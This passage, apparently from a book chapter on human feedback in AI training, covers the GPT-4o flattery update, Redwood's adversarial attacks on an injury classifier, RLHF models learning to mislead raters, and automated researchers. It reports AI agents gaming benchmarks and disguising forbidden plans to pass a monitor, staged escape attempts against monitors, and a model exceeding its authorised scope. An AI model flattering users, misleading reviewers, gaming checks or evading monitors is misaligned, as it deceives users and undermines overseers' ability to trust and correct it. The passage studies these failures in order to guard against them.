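The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so if both clips show the robot breaking its leg, the reward model can learn from her choice which fall was less bad, but not that both were unacceptable. The comparisons also record how consistently she prefers one clip, not how strongly. A person might always prefer a smooth car journey to a bumpy one, and a bumpy one to a fatal crash. From these answers, the reward model can learn the order but not that the second difference is much greater than the first. A team that wants to rule out a catastrophe would need to specify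 it separately, as Saunders and colleagues did with their blocker.

The method needs little human time. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

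People have to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play, so it was unreliable for the agent's later behaviour. DAgger addresses the same problem in driving.

### What the raters never see

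Christiano's method meets part of the definition of interactive machine learning. A person repeatedly inspects clips of the model's behavior and gives input meant to improve it, and later clips reflect the training so far. But the contractors had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task, didn't know how the algorithm worked, and couldn't tell what effect a particular answer had. The researchers who trained the backflip themselves came closer to meeting the full definition, since they could watch it improve within the hour.

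The software also used active learning to choose which pairs of clips to show. It trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which they disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

People who compare a chatbot's answers are usually further from the result of their choices than Crayons users, who see the wrong pixels change colour when they paint a bad stroke. A developer may pool the choices of thousands of raters and train a new model weeks later, and any one rater may never use it. A rater who rewards a confident tone because she mistakes it for expertise gets no immediate sign of her error.

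The developer's engineers see the effects of training mainly on charts. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents software that lets an engineer change a language model's settings or data while it trains, or return to an earlier version, and watch the result live. In one test, an expert who adjusted the learning rate (the size of each update) got a lower error than a fixed schedule did. This meets the requirement for prompt feedback, though the expert was responding to a measure of error rather than judging the model's answers. The software also logs every intervention so that others can replay it, and a safety assessor would want such a log too.

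In another demonstration, they trained a model to generate images imitating a computer desktop, using 746 recordings of real use gathered over 14 days. Instead of freezing the model, they kept replacing the public version with the latest one. It became noticeably better at simulating common tasks such as opening a browser.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, released an update to its GPT-4o model that was trained partly on these ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after starting the release, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

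OpenAI published two accounts of sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised it as "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

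An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone tells a chatbot that she wants to quit her job after one argument with her manager. The table shows scores for two possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting a week | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises her courage and tells her to quit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

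The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight. This can happen without any rater changing her mind, and an engineer who looks at either signal alone will see no change.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and a small number of users who were then given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

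The trial with users was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Expert testing was the only part of the process that didn't depend on what users liked or on questions written in advance.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version, but restoring it could not help anyone who had already followed bad advice.

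OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception or unreliability as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It began adding tests for flattery to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle changes and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

These are sensible changes, but the first depends on someone stopping a release because of vague unease. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many good updates the new rule would delay, or how long managers would follow it.

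The episode also shows a limit of correcting one answer at a time. A single flattering reply can look kind, and the harm may appear only across many conversations. A tester can look for this pattern by asking the same question twice, once as someone who favours a plan and once as someone who opposes it. If the model agrees with both, there is a problem that neither answer would reveal on its own.

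### Paying people to search for failures

OpenAI's testers missed the flattery partly because they weren't looking for it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the opposite approach and had people search repeatedly for one kind of failure. They wrote in a later retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that they had originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced that failure.

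One language model added a sentence to a story, and a second, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Each injury it missed counted as a catastrophe. The injuries were fictional, but the task resembles a safety-critical one because a single miss matters and the failure is hard to define in a formula.

The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled passages based on fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

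1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

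In the last round, the contractor saw a new score after every edit, much as a Crayons user sees a new tint after every stroke. But the classifier didn't change with each edit, so it learned from her much more slowly than she learned about it.

To be cautious, the researchers rejected any continuation that the final classifier scored above 0.18%. This excluded about a quarter of harmless passages but barely reduced quality, because the system could try another sentence. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

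| Measure | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in randomly drawn passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Both versions failed too rarely for the random test to detect any improvement. With two failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound is about $6.3/n$, so either version could have been missing up to 0.26% of injuries. The attacks gave a clearer result, since people needed about twice as long to find a failure in the final version.

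The system was still far from its aim. The 2,447 injuries came from a test of about 100,000 passages. The final classifier accepted roughly 74,000 of these, including the two injuries it missed. At that rate, 100 million accepted passages would contain about 2,700 injuries. A contractor using the tool could also still find a new failure in less than half an hour.

Doubling the search time also doesn't halve the risk, because search time depends on who is searching. Ziegler and colleagues found that their contractors tended to submit borderline cases. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries that the classifier still missed. They recommended stronger and more varied attacks, and warned that such a strict threshold might not work for other tasks. For example, a medical assistant that rejected a quarter of its good advice might be useless.

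Despite its limits, this is probably a better use of people's time than checking random outputs once failures become rare. But it only works if people can recognise a failure when they see one. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. Even so, two people labelled each test passage, and a third settled disagreements.

### When training makes errors harder to see

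Raters can't always recognise a failure, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for Christiano's method applied to language models, rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. If people approve some wrong answers, the model can earn more reward by producing the kind of wrong answer they miss.

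Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning by having people judge 250 of its outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program, which they could run and test. All earned more for correct judgements.

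The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from general comparisons of chatbot answers and once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements on this task. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Because people usually wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

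| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. Raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the result wasn't due to less effort. Most individual raters got worse at judging the work, so a few easily misled raters can't explain the result either.

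Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now passed more often. One program from the trained model passed every test that the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

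Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits probably made the problem worse. People had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. The models were also small by today's standards, and people could only judge an output right or wrong. But commercial raters may spend even less time on each answer, and a more capable model could presumably produce errors that take longer to find.

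Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a reviewer approves 70% of the correct ones. If she also approves 41% of the wrong ones, as raters did before the task-specific training, then 63% of the answers she approves are correct. If she instead approves 65% of the wrong ones, only 52% of the answers she approves are correct, so her approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right. A team that had measured her accuracy only on the old model would not know this and would still rely on her approval.

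The Road Runner agent got past its blocker in a similar way. A team that relies on reviewers therefore has to measure the reviewers' accuracy again after each round of training, using the new model's own errors. Planting older or artificial errors may not be enough. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a network's internal signals. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs in their study.

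### Letting AI systems find the corrections

In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an AI agent in *A3* that retrains language models to reduce problems such as flattery and political bias, with little human involvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the idea that August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied ten alignment failures, meaning ways in which a model acts against what its developers intend. These included deception, flattery and revealing private information.

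For each failure, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a description of it. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent retrained a small language model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents never saw the test questions.

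The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scored 50%. The overall score was the geometric mean, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. Scores of 50% and 2% have an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of only 10%. This was a good choice, because a separate experiment found that improvements on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests.

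For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark unknown to the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience of AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. Each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, and together they submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

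Chen and colleagues rightly don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods for each failure. If all 150 were equally good and random variation moved each score by about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. That wouldn't explain the whole difference on deception, but the chance to revise may explain much of the rest.

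In other runs, agents that started from a human idea and improved on it did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need the researchers' initial ideas, at least for problems with good benchmarks and a large published literature.

The fixes may have made the model worse at following instructions. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no drop was large enough to fail the check. In a safety-critical system, a correction that made the model ignore one more instruction in ten could easily do more harm than the original fault.

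A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and a review confirmed them. In 26 cases the agent had run the same method again to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods were included in the reported results. But both the agents and the reviewer used Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and the true number could be higher.

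Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods. Instead of judging each answer, a person has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The team inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. If all 25 looked right, up to 11% of the rest could still be faulty, according to the exact version of the rule of three. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts could find such faults even if it isn't looking for them.

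The same approach worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. One AI system conducted the test conversations and another graded them, so human judgement entered mainly through the instructions. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to failures that nobody has learned to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term "scalable oversight" for supervising models smarter than people, a problem for which there may be no reliable answer key to give the agents.

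### Safety cases for training runs

Developers can limit what a model is able to do, even when nobody can check its answers directly, and explain in a safety case why the limits should hold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, join a recent debate about using safety cases for the most advanced AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should justify both the development of such models, including training, and their deployment.

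In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a proposal of this kind, under which the company would need a safety case before it could continue a large training run. The decision would come earlier than under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which applied its process for severe risks to models released to outsiders and, in some cases, to models used inside the company. A model that practises with real software tools can cause damage before it is released or used internally, just as the Pong agent caused its catastrophes during training.

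Suppose a company is halfway through training a model to find and repair faults in software. Its engineers might argue that the model can't reach any computer outside a closed network, and that a monitor would catch any attempt to escape. To test the monitor, they stage 300 escape attempts, and it catches them all. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of attempts like these.

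The result is weaker than it looks because training will continue. If the model earns reward by getting around the monitor, it may learn methods that were not among the 300. The engineers should therefore let the safety case expire, perhaps after a fixed amount of further training, and then stage new attempts using whatever the model has learned since. If the closed network really is closed, it is stronger evidence than the monitor, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the model will try.

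People's corrections play a smaller part in such an argument, mainly by revealing dangers the engineers overlooked, as with the runway camera. A long list of corrected failures doesn't show that the model is safe, especially if training has also made its remaining errors harder to spot.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI responded by withholding the whole model, much as it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, but this time before the public had used it.

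It is easier to judge whether a model exceeded its permissions than to judge the quality of complicated work. An engineer may not understand why a 10,000-line program is wrong, but she can check a log to see whether the model opened a file or contacted a computer without permission. Limits on access don't cover harm that a model does with the access it was given, such as hiding a fault in the program it was asked to repair.
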